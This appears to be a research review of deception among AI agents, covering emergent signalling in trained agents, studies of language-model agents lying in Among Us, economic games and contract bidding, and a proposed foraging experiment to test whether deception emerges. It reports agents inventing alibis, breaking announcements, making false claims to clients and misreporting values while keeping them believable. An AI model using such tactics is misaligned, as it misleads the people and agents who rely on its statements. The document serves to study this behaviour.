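Whether this counts as deception depends on whether the gifts continue. Suppose an agent could earn 1 per round by picking apples, and a rival gives it 1.2 per round to stay away. If the agent values gifts as much as apples, it is better off and has not been misled. But if the rival stops the gifts once the agent has given up visiting the orchard, the agent may stay away for some time, because it no longer gets any evidence that picking apples would earn it more. It is then behaving as though another gift were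 coming, and the rival benefits, which fits the functional definition of deception. Chelărescu uses the word more broadly, to include leading others into an arrangement that is worse for the group as a whole. An agent could do this through bribery without creating any false belief.

Manipulated rewards could also be harder to recover from than false messages. In Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment, the team recovered from misleading messages when it resumed training, because its rewards still reflected how well it was doing. If a rival can change the rewards as well, more training may strengthen the team's mistakes instead of correcting them.

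This is still an argument, since Chelărescu reviews other people's work and reports no experiments. The studies in the review did find that incentives can change behaviour and increase cooperation. Yang and colleagues warn that an agent might misuse its incentives, but the review cites no experiment in which one learned to do so. It does cite a 2020 attack in which researchers cut the win rate of a team playing the video game StarCraft II from 98.9% to zero by manipulating what a single member observed. The attack shows how much damage one misled agent can do to its team, but it did not involve changing the agent's rewards.

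## Language-model agents that deceive in words and in movement

Language-model agents, unlike agents trained from scratch, start with a human language and many human accounts of deceit. Experiments with them can therefore show deception being used, but not a signalling system emerging. In the studies below, the agents' networks don't change during the experiment. The agents read the rules, their role and a record of recent events, then produce a sentence or an action. These studies are relevant because some combine speech and movement, and because agents often misled others without being told to.

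### Among Us in Minecraft

Ahn and colleagues built a version of Among Us in the video game Minecraft. Vision-language models, which process images as well as text, control six crewmates and two imposters. In the task phase, the agents move around and can't talk. Each crewmate has three short missions, while the imposters look for chances to kill. When an agent reports a body or presses an emergency button, the survivors meet in a central room, where each can speak up to three times before they vote on whom to expel. The imposters win if the surviving crewmates no longer outnumber them, or if the match exceeds 200 steps. The crewmates win by finishing all the missions or voting out both imposters.

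At each step, the model writes a short program that can combine several movements, such as approaching a victim, attacking and running for cover. Imposters also state the purpose of many of their actions in private lines. These lines give some evidence of purpose that movement alone would not, although a model's stated reason may not be what caused the action.

Two of the researchers labelled 48 matches by hand and identified 23 kinds of deceptive act. The eleven nonverbal ones include pretending to do a mission, stalking a victim and leaving a body unreported. The twelve verbal ones include inventing an alibi and claiming to have witnessed something that didn't happen. A language model then labelled the later matches. Its labels correlated with human labels at 0.71, compared with 0.80 between the two researchers.

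Imposters with only a first-person view made no kills in ten matches. Their win rate fell from 40% to zero with one model and from 40% to 20% with another, whose only win came when time ran out. Crewmates with the same restriction also struggled. Ahn and colleagues therefore gave every agent, in addition to the images, a text description of the whole map that included where it had last seen the others. All their later results depend on this help, which makes it much easier for an imposter to find a victim and avoid witnesses.

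### Which acts went with winning

The first main experiment had 192 matches. Two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B, each played against itself, with 16 versions of the imposters, two versions of the crewmates and three matches per combination. The imposters differed in how they remembered events, whether they planned ahead and whether they reflected after meetings. Some were given a prompt with deception tactics and worked examples, while others were given only the rules and their role.

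None of these four components had a statistically significant effect on the imposters' win rate, but changing both the crewmates' memory and their planning reduced the GPT-4.1-mini imposters' win rate from 60% to 25%. Imposters without the list of tactics still deceived, and they stalked, killed out of sight and fled more often than those with it. In Rescue the General, the red player learned to deceive only with a special bonus. This difference is likely because the language models had been trained on text about deception, and probably on text about Among Us itself.

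Ahn and colleagues then calculated how the number of times each act occurred in a match correlated with an imposter win.

| Act | Times labelled | Correlation with winning |
|---|---|---|
| Killing while avoiding witnesses | 618 | +0.43 |
| Fleeing after a kill | 352 | +0.41 |
| Leaving a body unreported | 187 | +0.27 |
| Stalking a victim | 1,803 | +0.21 |
| Making a counter-accusation | 1,610 | +0.16 |
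| Inventing an alibi | 692 | −0.02 |
| Pretending to do a mission | 2,194 | −0.07 |

They conclude that nonverbal deception is more decisive than verbal deception. The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because killing crewmates is itself a way to win. A match with more kills will usually have more unseen kills and escapes, and the imposters will be more likely to win it, even if nobody forms a false belief. A better test would compare imposters that made the same number of kills but differed in how many were seen.

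Lies may also have mattered little because the crewmates rarely voted well, so imposters had less need of a convincing alibi. The crewmates won 105 of the 192 matches, but only seven of those by voting out the imposters. In the 96 matches with GPT-4.1-mini, they never won that way. With better voters, verbal deception could be more strongly related to winning.

### The best and worst imposters

In a second experiment, each of 12 models played as imposters against every model, including itself, as crewmates. Each pairing played two matches in each of four configurations, for a total of 1,152 matches. Ahn and colleagues labelled the deceptive acts of only six models, the three with the highest imposter win rates (66–71%) and the three with the lowest (37–47%).

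The top three and bottom three models differed most in faked missions, averaging 12.64 and 1.91 per match, a 6.6-fold gap. Across the six models, faked missions correlated with the win rate at +0.72, but across matches in the first experiment the correlation was −0.07. Both results can be true, since a model that often fakes missions may win because it is better at the game in general, even if faking more missions in a particular match makes no difference.

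Other results support this explanation. Across the 12 models, those that won more often as imposters also tended to win more often as crewmates (a correlation of 0.71). To fake a mission, an agent has to find its way to the right place and behave like a competent crewmate, so a model that navigates poorly will fake fewer missions. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that some acts they count as deception, including faked missions, may partly reflect ordinary good play.

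Six models are also too few for firm conclusions. A correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and choosing only the best and worst models tends to exaggerate correlations. Ahn and colleagues therefore use these figures to compare directions and relative sizes, not to draw statistical inferences. For example, counter-accusation had a correlation of −0.52 with winning, even though the bottom models made only slightly more counter-accusations per match than the top ones (7.57 against 7.16).

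The researchers identify two successful styles. Two Gemini models relied mainly on behaving like crewmates, while Kimi-K2.5 relied more on false statements, which made up 43.2% of its deceptive acts. Qwen3.5-9B had almost the same profile as Kimi-K2.5, with 43.5% false statements and a similar share of crewmate-like behaviour, but it won only 36.5% of its matches as imposter, compared with 66.7% for Kimi-K2.5. So the mix of acts can't explain Kimi-K2.5's success. It may have deceived more skilfully or played better in general.

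### Outright lies or vague answers

Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, studied a text-only version of Among Us. They ran 1,100 games, each with four to eight players controlled by Llama 3.2. The players chose their moves from a menu and spoke freely in meetings. Another language model, Gemini, classified what they said. About 98% of utterances were directives, such as a suggestion to check a particular room. Imposters made factual claims slightly more often than crewmates (1.7% of utterances against 0.5%), mostly to explain themselves or deny something.

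Of the utterances that Gemini labelled as deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation and only 2.2% were falsification. An equivocating imposter might say that it had been near the storage room but hadn't really seen what happened. No type of deception reliably predicted who won.

Ahn and colleagues' counts suggest the opposite preference. About 92% of the roughly 4,500 verbal acts labelled in their first experiment were falsification, and 1% were equivocation. Both studies take these categories from Buller and Burgoon, so the theory doesn't explain the difference. The models and prompts differed, but the labelling probably mattered too. Eight of Ahn and colleagues' twelve verbal labels are kinds of falsification and only two are kinds of equivocation, while Milkowski and Weninger used one broad label for each. Milkowski and Weninger also compared the labels between imposters and crewmates. Crewmates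 have no secret role to protect, so some of their "equivocation" may just be vague speech. Neither study reliably estimates how language models in general prefer to deceive.

Milkowski and Weninger also found more equivocation in games with more expulsions (a correlation of 0.57), and suggest that imposters become more evasive under pressure. A simpler explanation is that games with more expulsions have more meetings, and so more speech to label.

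### Declared attacks

Other studies compare what an agent announces with what it does, which avoids having to judge what an utterance means. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), 20 agents controlled by GPT-5-mini build up industry and military forces, attack their neighbours and draw on a shared natural resource. An agent can win by surviving to the end or by eliminating everyone else, but all of them lose if the resource runs out. The researchers misled the agents about one rule, telling them that green energy would restore the resource when it could only slow its loss.

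In some versions, each agent declares whom it will attack next turn, if anyone. Bhandary and colleagues count a declaration as a lie if the agent then does something else. The share of false declarations rose from 44% without permission to lie to 65% with explicit permission. Most of the increase came from cases where an agent named one target and attacked another, which rose from 17% to 34% of declarations. Agents also often threatened an attack and didn't carry it out. They rarely promised peace and then attacked (about 0.4% to 2% of declarations).

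This definition also counts a change of plan as a lie. Between the declaration and the attack, a target may build up its forces or another agent may eliminate it. An agent that changes its plan in response has made a false declaration without meaning to mislead anyone. Changes of plan don't readily explain why permission raised the rate by 21 percentage points, so agents probably lied on purpose in some cases. It is unclear how many of the original 44% were deliberate.

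The low rate of broken peace promises is also hard to interpret, because it is a share of all declarations. If agents promised peace in only 4% of declarations, a rate of 2% would mean they broke half of those promises.

Bhandary and colleagues compare whole populations, so they can't show whether false declarations benefited the agents that made them. Allowing declarations reduced the share of runs that exhausted the resource from 40% to 7%, but it also reduced the share of agents that survived from 65% to 35% and slightly increased attacks. When agents could see how truthful their neighbours had been, they lied roughly as often but broke fewer promises of peace.

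### Promises that agents did not make

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on six standard economic games. They told each model what it and the other players had supposedly announced, instructed it to maximise its own payout, and had it choose an action privately. They counted an action as a lie if it differed from the model's own announcement. By this measure, models lied in 56.6% of scenarios on average.

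The researchers also classified each lie by whom it would help if the others kept their word. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a volunteer gets $0 and everyone else gets $1, but if nobody volunteers, everyone loses $5. Suppose a model has announced that it will volunteer. It can back out and gain $1 without hurting the group if another player has announced the same, but if nobody else has, everyone loses $5.

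Models broke promises in 72.9% of the opportunities to benefit themselves without harming the group, compared with 38.4% of the opportunities to benefit at the group's expense. They also broke promises in 27.7% of the opportunities to help others with no gain to themselves, and in 19.3% of those where breaking the promise would help nobody.

However, the experimenters wrote the announcements, so the models were breaking promises they had not chosen to make. The other players existed only in the prompt, so there was nobody to deceive. A model could therefore be counted as lying just for following its instructions to choose the action with the highest payout. In another of the games, a player with five tokens decides how many to contribute to a shared pot and earns most by contributing none. A player that always contributed none would be counted as lying whenever its assigned announcement was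 from 1 to 5, which would be 83% of the time if all six possible announcements were equally common.

The models' written reasoning also gives little sign of planned deceit. Another language model examined the reasoning behind 20,428 of the broken promises and, for most of the models tested, found little or no acknowledgement that they were breaking a promise. Shi and colleagues suggest that these agents were optimising their payoffs without considering their promises, but note that written reasoning may be incomplete.

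### Plans, announcements and actions

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addressed some of these problems by having five agents play the same kinds of game together for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made an announcement, and acted after seeing the others' announcements. Comparing the plan with the announcement helps separate a deliberate lie from a change of mind.

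When all five agents used the same model, the rate of broken announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its announcements in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, but broke 61.9% in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.6% in a game about whether to go to a bar that might be crowded. In the cases with the highest rates, more than 90% of the broken announcements matched a private plan to say one thing and do another. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where it had planned only 4.5% of its broken announcements.

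Even a planned false announcement may not deceive anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. Each earns 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but any individual does better by ordering the expensive dish. Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, and earned 2.99 each. GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, and earned 2.00 each.

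The Llama agents' false announcements accompanied cooperation, so they don't look like attempts to exploit the others. The GPT-5.2 agents rated their trust in each other at only about 1 out of 5, so they probably didn't believe each other's announcements. The functional definition of deception requires a signal to mislead and to benefit the sender, and neither case clearly meets it.

Some agents changed their behaviour as they saw the results. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude agents broke all of their announcements in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. After the first round, their prompts included trust ratings based on what had happened, but their networks did not change. GPT-5.2 agents in the same game kept breaking at least 90% of their announcements.

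Groups of different models provide better evidence of exploitation. Some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as cheap talk, so their payoffs differed from the first round through the tenth. An agent that loses by relying on a false announcement has been misled, even if the speaker's model would not have fooled a copy of itself.

### Bidders that rewrite their instructions

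*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) came closer to studying how deception develops. In each of 50 business scenarios, two agents compete for a client's contract. Each agent's only goal is to win, and each has a private profile listing its real abilities, costs and deadlines. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the agents claim. A separate auditor, also GPT-4o, compares the claims with the profiles.

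After a session, an agent reviews what happened and rewrites its own instructions. Ying and colleagues call this evolution, but each agent does it only once and its network stays the same. When GPT-5 was given no instructions about deception, its win rate rose from 6% to 48% after the rewrite, and the share of its turns containing a false claim rose from 64% to 78%. All six models won more often and made false claims in a larger share of turns.

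Ying and colleagues conclude that competition can make deception emerge spontaneously. But agents made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions before any instructions were rewritten and without permission to deceive, so competition may have strengthened this tendency but didn't create it. The rewritten instructions could also have improved the bids in other ways, such as by addressing the client's needs more directly, so the higher win rates don't show how much the false claims helped.

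A comparison with agents told to favour honesty is inconclusive. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, won every contract, but the auditor found that these agents still made false claims in about 40% of turns. Gemini averaged more than five distinct false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without guidance.

Deception is easier to sustain because the client can't check any claim and its network is fixed, like those of the team that the self-interested agent misled in Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment. Ying and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulation may not capture how reputations develop.

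### Why the rates cannot be compared

These studies report very different rates of lying because they measure different things.

| Study | What the agent wants | What counts as a lie | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milkowski and Weninger | To win as an imposter | A statement that a classifier labels as falsification | 2.2% of deceptive utterances |
| Bhandary and colleagues | To survive or eliminate rivals | A declared attack that differs from the next action | 44% of declarations without permission, 65% with it |
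| Shi and colleagues, single games | The highest payout | An action that differs from an assigned announcement | 56.6% of scenarios |
| Shi and colleagues, repeated games | The highest payout over ten rounds | An action that differs from the agent's own announcement | 0% to 98.6%, depending on model and game |
| Ying and colleagues | To win a contract | At least one false claim in a session | 84% to 94% of sessions before rewriting, without permission |

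The same behaviour can produce different rates depending on what researchers count. Suppose a bidder makes four claims per session, each with an independent 40% chance of being false. Its rate is 40% if researchers count false claims, but about 87% (1 − 0.6⁴) if they count sessions with at least one false claim.

The rate at which an agent breaks its announcements also depends on the number of available actions. An agent that acted at random would contradict its announcement half the time in a game with two options and five times out of six in a game with six. These rates therefore can't show which model is more deceptive unless the models play the same games under the same rules. Even then, they don't show whether anyone believed the announcements.

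### Movements that partners ignored

*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tests whether one agent's behaviour affects another's choice. Two agents share a virtual room with two boxes, and only the first agent knows which one contains a reward. The first agent gains if its partner picks the box with the reward in the cooperative version, or the other box in the competitive version. Over ten rounds, both agents can move, turn and change their facial expression, and they talk in every third round. At the end, the box nearer to the partner opens.

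The researchers tested 11 open vision-language models, each in 200 trials. They scored whether the informed agent's movement and gaze pointed towards the reward, and whether the partner's final choice followed those cues. A score near 1 means the partner reliably followed the cues, 0 means it chose no better than chance, and −1 means it consistently did the opposite.

Most models failed to give clear cues. MiniCPM, for example, changed its facial expression often, but its movements hardly indicated either box. One of the InternVL models clearly indicated the right box by movement and gaze when cooperating, but its partner's score for following those cues was near zero. A Qwen model mostly walked towards the reward even in the competitive version, where it should have been hiding the reward's location. None of the vision-language models both gave clear cues and had a partner that responded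 to them. The researchers measured the partner's choice and did not measure its beliefs directly, but cues that don't affect the choice can't help the agent that gives them.

Replacing the pictures with blank ones barely changed the outcomes for two models tested, and one of them gave clearer cues without the pictures. Like the collapse in Among Us under first-person vision, this suggests that current models have trouble using what they see to act in a shared space.

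The exception was PCM-LLM, which combines a language model with a separate component for reasoning about others' beliefs. In the competitive version, when the informed agent wasn't modelling its partner's beliefs, the partner followed its cues closely, with a score of 0.90. When the informed agent was trying to deceive, the score fell to −0.44, which Yan and colleagues interpret as successful deception.

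In the same condition, PCM-LLM's gaze score, which also takes facial expression into account, was 0.74, so the agent still mostly indicated the real reward. Its partner therefore seems to have gone wrong by distrusting accurate cues, not by following false ones. This isn't a simple case of an agent pointing to the wrong box, though it could be a double bluff.

### How both findings can hold

Ahn and colleagues found that nonverbal acts correlated with winning, while Yan and colleagues found that nonverbal cues had almost no effect on a partner. Differences between the models may explain part of this discrepancy. Yan and colleagues tested only open models with up to 15 billion parameters, whereas the most successful imposters in Ahn and colleagues' study included Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Larger models might give and interpret cues better. Yan and colleagues also had no human players for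 comparison, so it is unclear how easy the cues were to read.

The more important difference is whether a movement has to be seen to work. An imposter that kills and runs away benefits when nobody sees it. The crewmates don't have to interpret its movements, and seeing them would only make the crewmates suspicious. In the game with two boxes, the informed agent can succeed through movement only if its partner notices a cue, works out what it means and acts on it. A model could therefore be good at hiding its actions and poor at communicating through them.

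Faked missions are the closest match in Among Us, because they deceive only if a crewmate sees the imposter and takes it for another crewmate. They were the most common act in the first experiment but had almost no correlation with winning, as one would expect if other agents paid little attention to them. The large gap between the best and worst models could mean that faked missions work better when capable models use them, or only that capable models also behave more like crewmates. Ahn and colleagues report who won but not what the crewmates believed after watching a faked mission, so their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

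## Experimental designs that could show both phenomena emerging

An experiment on emergence has to start with agents that know no language, unlike the studies of language models. It also has to give the agents a reason to mislead each other and bodies that others can watch. None of the experiments described so far trained agents from scratch with a message channel, visible movement and an adjustable conflict of interest.

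### What the experiment needs

Researchers need to vary how far the agents' interests agree, because testing a single level of conflict can't show where agents stop being honest. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) describes games in which interests partly agree as having mixed motives. It finds that the overwhelming majority of the 144 distinct games in which two players each have two choices involve some common interest. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) adds that Crawford and Sobel's limit on communication applies to any network architecture. If agents don't communicate at one level of conflict, the incentives may be responsible, and testing other levels helps to check this.

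One agent must also know something that another needs to know. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists private information as a possible cause of deception, miscoordination and conflict. Without private information, an agent that watches another's movements can learn at most what that agent will do next, as in the pursuit game.

The informed agent's movements should be visible and also serve its own task. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* calls a game "communication-assisted" if agents can act as well as send signals, and pursue a goal other than communication. When an agent moves only to signal, its movement works much like a message. But if it also has to reach food, a misleading movement may hinder it, and researchers can measure by how much. *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (2025) finds that agents often perform worse at a task when they also use their actions to communicate.

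Agents should meet repeatedly and be able to recognise each other. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) shows that a biased sender and a receiver who keep meeting can settle on a compromise that suits the true state, because each can punish the other for departing from it. Dafoe and colleagues describe reputation as collateral that an agent loses if it behaves badly. Repeated meetings may therefore discourage deception, but they also let an agent build trust and then abuse it. To tell which happens, researchers need to compare repeated meetings with anonymous ones.

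The population should include agents with different interests, because liars can keep succeeding when most senders are honest, as in the earlier example where 80% of senders report the food's location truthfully.

Finally, the reward should not include a bonus for deceiving. *AI Deception* distinguishes deception that agents are explicitly trained to pursue from deception that emerges without such an incentive. A bonus or an instruction can also produce more deception than the task would sustain. In one comparison by Ying and colleagues, bidders with permission to deceive made false claims in 62% of turns and won 66% of contracts, while bidders whose instructions didn't mention deception made false claims in 36% of turns and won 80% of contracts.

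### What researchers have proposed

Researchers have suggested many parts of such an experiment, often for other purposes. Lazaridou and Baroni noted growing attention to agents whose interests diverge, and warned that these agents might share information only when it raised their own reward, which would discourage others from listening. They also asked whether nonverbal communication could be a stepping stone to more complex forms, since movements, unlike new symbols, already affect the agents' world. Their closing list of open questions omits deception but includes the problem that researchers usually test agents with the partners they trained with, so success may show only that those partners have adapted to each other.

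Galke, Ram and Raviv (2022), in *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution*, asked why neural agents fail to reproduce some results from experiments with people. For example, larger groups of people create more systematic languages, but larger groups of agents often don't. They suggest this is because neural networks have enough memory to learn every partner's peculiarities, and because agents rarely take turns as speaker and listener. Both explanations concern the structure of language, and neither involves conflict. All 15 entries in the paper's table of experiments are tasks in which the receiver picks out or reconstructs what the sender observed.

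Both suggestions could still affect deception. An agent that plays both speaker and listener might learn from listening how to mislead other listeners. Limited memory could encourage agents to share a code, but it could also stop them from remembering who has lied to them. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (Galke and Raviv, 2025) describes emergent communication as a test bed for finding which pressures act on agents as they learn to communicate. Researchers could add a conflict of interest to those pressures.

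Dafoe and colleagues call for more research on mixed-motive settings, where they see the incentive to deceive as the fundamental problem for communication. They mainly want to help agents cooperate despite this incentive, so they discuss remedies such as costly signals, reputation and rules that reward honesty. Peters and colleagues suggest that partial competition may be vital for robust communication because it lets agents learn to use and detect lies.

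Recent foraging experiments are a practical starting point. *From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) placed two agents on a five-by-five grid with two items of different value. Each agent saw the value of only one item and could send one of four symbols at every step. If they picked up the more valuable item together, both earned 1 plus a bonus for speed. Otherwise, both lost 1. The agents trained separately and succeeded in more than 95% of rounds.

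Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues made the agents in their game invisible to each other by default so that they couldn't signal by movement. They also report that agents without messages could learn to get information by watching a partner. The game therefore lets researchers control communication through both messages and movement, but its agents always share a reward, so they have no reason to mislead each other.

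*Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* (2026) compares cooperation with competition. Its agents can see each other but never the food, so they can learn where it is only from their neighbours. In the competitive version, food that one agent collects becomes unavailable to everyone for a time. In the cooperative version, it becomes unavailable only to that agent. The agents can see whether a neighbour has been rewarded, but the neighbour doesn't choose to send this cue.

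*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment that tests honesty better, although its agents are generative models that already know about deceit. An informed agent reports the values of several cells to a second agent, which chooses a cell using only those reports. The informed agent then chooses from the remaining cells. Researchers can compare every report with the true value. The informed agent often lied, usually by reporting a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2, which made the wrong cell look better while keeping the reports believable.

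### A game with two foragers

The following design is an illustration with invented payoffs. Two agents forage on a seven-by-seven grid. In each round, food appears in the top left or top right corner with equal probability. One agent, the scout, starts in the middle of the bottom row and knows where the food is. The other, the follower, doesn't. The scout can send one of three symbols or stay silent. The follower observes the signal, if any, and the scout's first three moves, then commits to a corner.

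If only the scout reaches the food, it eats 5 units. If both reach it, they can dig up more together and each eats 4. Each agent's reward is

own food + λ × the other's food

When λ is 1, the agents share a reward, as in a reference game. When λ is 0, each agent's reward depends only on its own food. When λ is −1, any gain for one agent is an equal loss for the other.

| λ | Scout's reward if the follower finds the food | Scout's reward if the follower misses it | What the scout gains if the follower finds it |
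|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | +3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| 0 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| −1 | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The scout earns 4 + 4λ if the follower finds the food and 5 if it doesn't, so it benefits from the follower finding the food only when λ is above 0.25. The follower earns 4 + 4λ if it finds the food and 5λ if it doesn't. The difference, 4 − λ, is positive at every level, so the follower always benefits from accurate information.

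Researchers would train the agents with the message channel on or off and the scout's movements visible or masked, at each of five levels of λ, giving 20 conditions. They would run each condition ten times, starting from different random networks each time, for a total of 200 runs. Each agent would learn only from its own reward and have no access to the other's network.

Before the agents meet, each learns to walk to food it can see. Without this stage, a scout that navigated badly could look like one that was hiding its destination. *Visual Theory of Mind Enables the Invention of Proto-Writing* (2025) proposes a similar order in its "Signification Games", where agents learn useful behaviour before communication emerges.

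### Why deception may not last

The scout's shortest route takes nine moves, six up and three sideways, in any order. Without lengthening the route, it can reveal its destination by going sideways at once or hide it by starting with three moves up. It can also feint by taking one step towards the wrong corner before going up. A feint adds two moves, and the scout loses 0.2 units of food for each extra move. The table shows the scout's average reward without messages when λ is 0.

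| Scout's route | Follower trusts the first sideways step | Follower ignores the route |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways towards the food | 4 | 4.5 |
| Up first | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Feint | 4.6 | 4.1 |

A feint is the scout's best choice only if the follower trusts the scout's route. A follower that keeps losing food this way should learn to ignore it, and the scout would then do better to go up first. If agents respond sensibly to their rewards, they should signal honestly when λ is 1 or 0.5 and conceal the food's location at the three lower levels. Deception should appear only while the follower is still learning.

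To test whether deception can last, researchers could run a second version in which 80% of scouts have a λ of 1 and 20% have a λ of −1, the same proportions as in the earlier example of honest and lying senders. Followers would earn only their own food. If the honest scouts always go sideways towards the food and the hostile ones always feint, a follower that trusts every scout earns 3.2 units on average, compared with 2 if it guesses. A hostile scout earns 4.6 units by feinting but only 2.5 if it goes up first and the follower has to guess, so it has a reason to keep feinting.

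In half of these runs, each scout would have its own colour and would stay with the same follower for ten rounds. In the other half, partners would be anonymous and would change every round. Combined with the same four combinations of messages and visibility, this gives eight conditions, and ten runs of each adds 80 runs. A recognisable scout that always misleads should succeed only once with each follower, because the follower then finds the corner empty. A scout could also be honest for nine rounds and feint in the tenth. To detect this, researchers would have to compare early and late rounds instead of averaging over all ten.

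### What each result would look like

In runs with no messages and no visible movement, the follower should find the food about half the time. A higher rate would mean that the follower was getting information some other way, such as from the length of the round. In the other conditions, the follower's success rate narrows down the possible explanations, and further comparisons can distinguish between those that remain.

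| Result | Follower's success rate | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest signalling | Above 50% | The follower changes corners when researchers replace the scout's signal with the one for the other corner |
| Concealment | About 50% | The scout reveals less when it is visible than when it is masked, and an honest signal would have helped the follower |
| Deception by message | Below 50% | Changing only the message changes the follower's choice, and the scout earns more than it would with an honest message |
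| Deception by movement | Below 50% | Changing only the visible route changes the follower's choice, and the scout stops feinting when its movement is masked |
| Failure to learn | About 50% | The agents behave in much the same way at every λ, including 1 |

In the mixed population, researchers would have to calculate these rates separately for each kind of scout, because the overall success rate could be 80% even if hostile scouts misled the follower every time.

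Concealment is easy to confuse with a failure to learn, because the follower succeeds about half the time in both cases. There are 84 shortest routes to each corner, and 20 begin with three moves up, so a scout that picked a shortest route at random would hide its destination in about 24% of rounds. A trained network may not pick at random, so the masked runs are a better baseline. If scouts began with three moves up in 90% of rounds when visible and 30% when masked, this would be good evidence that they were hiding their destination.

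Uninformative messages are harder to explain. Researchers could take a pair that had developed no code at λ = 0, raise λ to 1 and continue training. If a code soon appeared, the networks could learn one, and the conflict had probably prevented it. A failure to communicate at λ = 0.5 might also mean that the agents need more training, because informing the follower is worth only 1 to the scout there, compared with 3 at λ = 1.

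Researchers should save the agents' networks throughout training, because the agents may never settle. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) studies reinforcement learners in a version of Crawford and Sobel's game. When the sender was biased, the simulations ended in cycles in which the sender changed its messages and the receiver changed how it interpreted them. In the foraging game, a follower might succeed 90% of the time in one phase of a cycle and 10% in the next. Its average of 50% would look like no communication, although the scout had repeatedly misled it.

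Ten runs per condition can reveal large differences but not rule out rare results. If deception appeared in none of the ten runs, it could still emerge in as many as 26% of all runs (an upper limit with 95% confidence). The thousands of rounds within a run don't lower this limit, because they all involve the same trained agents.

### Controls

Researchers can block the scout's messages or replace a message with one from another round. They can also replace the scout's movement by showing the follower a recorded route while the scout walks its own. If both channels are available, researchers should change one at a time, because a scout might send a false message and still walk straight to the food. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach with language models, testing separately whether agents respond to a message's content, the presence of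 any text, the supposed sender, or the message combined with observed behaviour.

In another control, researchers train a new scout at λ = 0 with a follower that has trained only with honest scouts and no longer learns. When messages are the only signal, the scout earns 4 if it reports honestly, 4.5 if its messages are useless and 5 if it lies successfully. The benefit of lying is therefore twice as large when measured against honesty as when measured against useless messages. If the scout learns to lie to this follower but not to one that is still learning, it is capable of deception, and the ordinary follower's ability to adapt probably kept it from lying.

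The agents should also meet unfamiliar partners, but strangers may use different codes, so an honest message could look like a lie. In Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues' game, an agent trained with one partner failed even with a copy of itself, because it understood its partner's symbols but not its own. Training in larger groups, or sometimes with copies of themselves, helped agents use symbols they could understand. Tests of false messages should therefore use scouts and followers that share a code. Movement signals should transfer between groups more easily, because honest scouts in every group have to walk to the food.

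A final control is to check the follower's beliefs with a probe, a second network that reads the follower's internal activity. Successful coordination doesn't show that the follower believes what the scout does, because agents can coordinate while interpreting signals differently, as *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) reports. Researchers can train the probe to predict the food's location in rounds where the follower sees the food, so its belief should be correct, and then apply the probe to rounds where the follower depends on the scout. A probe trained instead to predict the true location in rounds with a lying scout may learn to reverse the lie and give the right answer even though the follower believes the wrong one.

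### Whether anyone can interpret the signals

One objection is that signals become harder to understand as the agents' world becomes richer. The ambiguity of implicit signals that Wittner describes affects researchers as well as agents. Lazaridou and Baroni compare decoding an emergent language to linguistic fieldwork with an alien race. Agents may not even use a symbol consistently from one turn to the next.

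This is a good reason to start with two corners and three visible moves. In such a small game, researchers only have to change the scout's signal and see where the follower goes, without translating the signal. They can then add features one at a time, such as several patches of different value. These patches would allow small exaggerations like those in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, whereas a clear signal in the two-corner game can only be right or wrong.

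Simple games also have a drawback. Boldt and Mortensen warn that studying one aspect of language at a time may miss how it interacts with others, since removing an element from a complex system can change the system's behaviour unpredictably. The foraging design partly addresses this by testing messages and movement separately and together. For example, a follower might trust messages until it can see the scout and then rely on movement, because the scout loses food by feinting but not by sending a false message. Researchers would miss this if they tested only one channel. But a result from this game might not hold in a larger world, so researchers would have to repeat the tests there.

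### Whether the payoffs already contain the result

A more serious objection is that if a designer builds in a conflict, deception may emerge simply because the payoffs reward it. At λ = −1, the scout earns 5 when the follower goes to the wrong corner and nothing when the follower finds the food. It would not be surprising if a capable learning algorithm found a way to misdirect the follower.

The objection is partly right, because the designer chooses the payoffs and the experiment therefore can't show how often such conflicts arise in nature or among deployed systems. But a motive to mislead doesn't guarantee deception. The self-interested agents in the negotiation game mostly sent meaningless strings instead of lies, and the red player in Rescue the General didn't learn to deceive without a bonus. The scout can also stay silent or hide its route, and by the payoff table, hiding should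 usually outlast feinting when all scouts have the same interests.

Revealing information to a competitor doesn't always harm the agent that reveals it. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) models two foragers that split rewards and may both waste effort on exploring. Letting each respond to a cue that the other had found food often removed this wasteful outcome, and their combined payoff rose by up to 20.9%.

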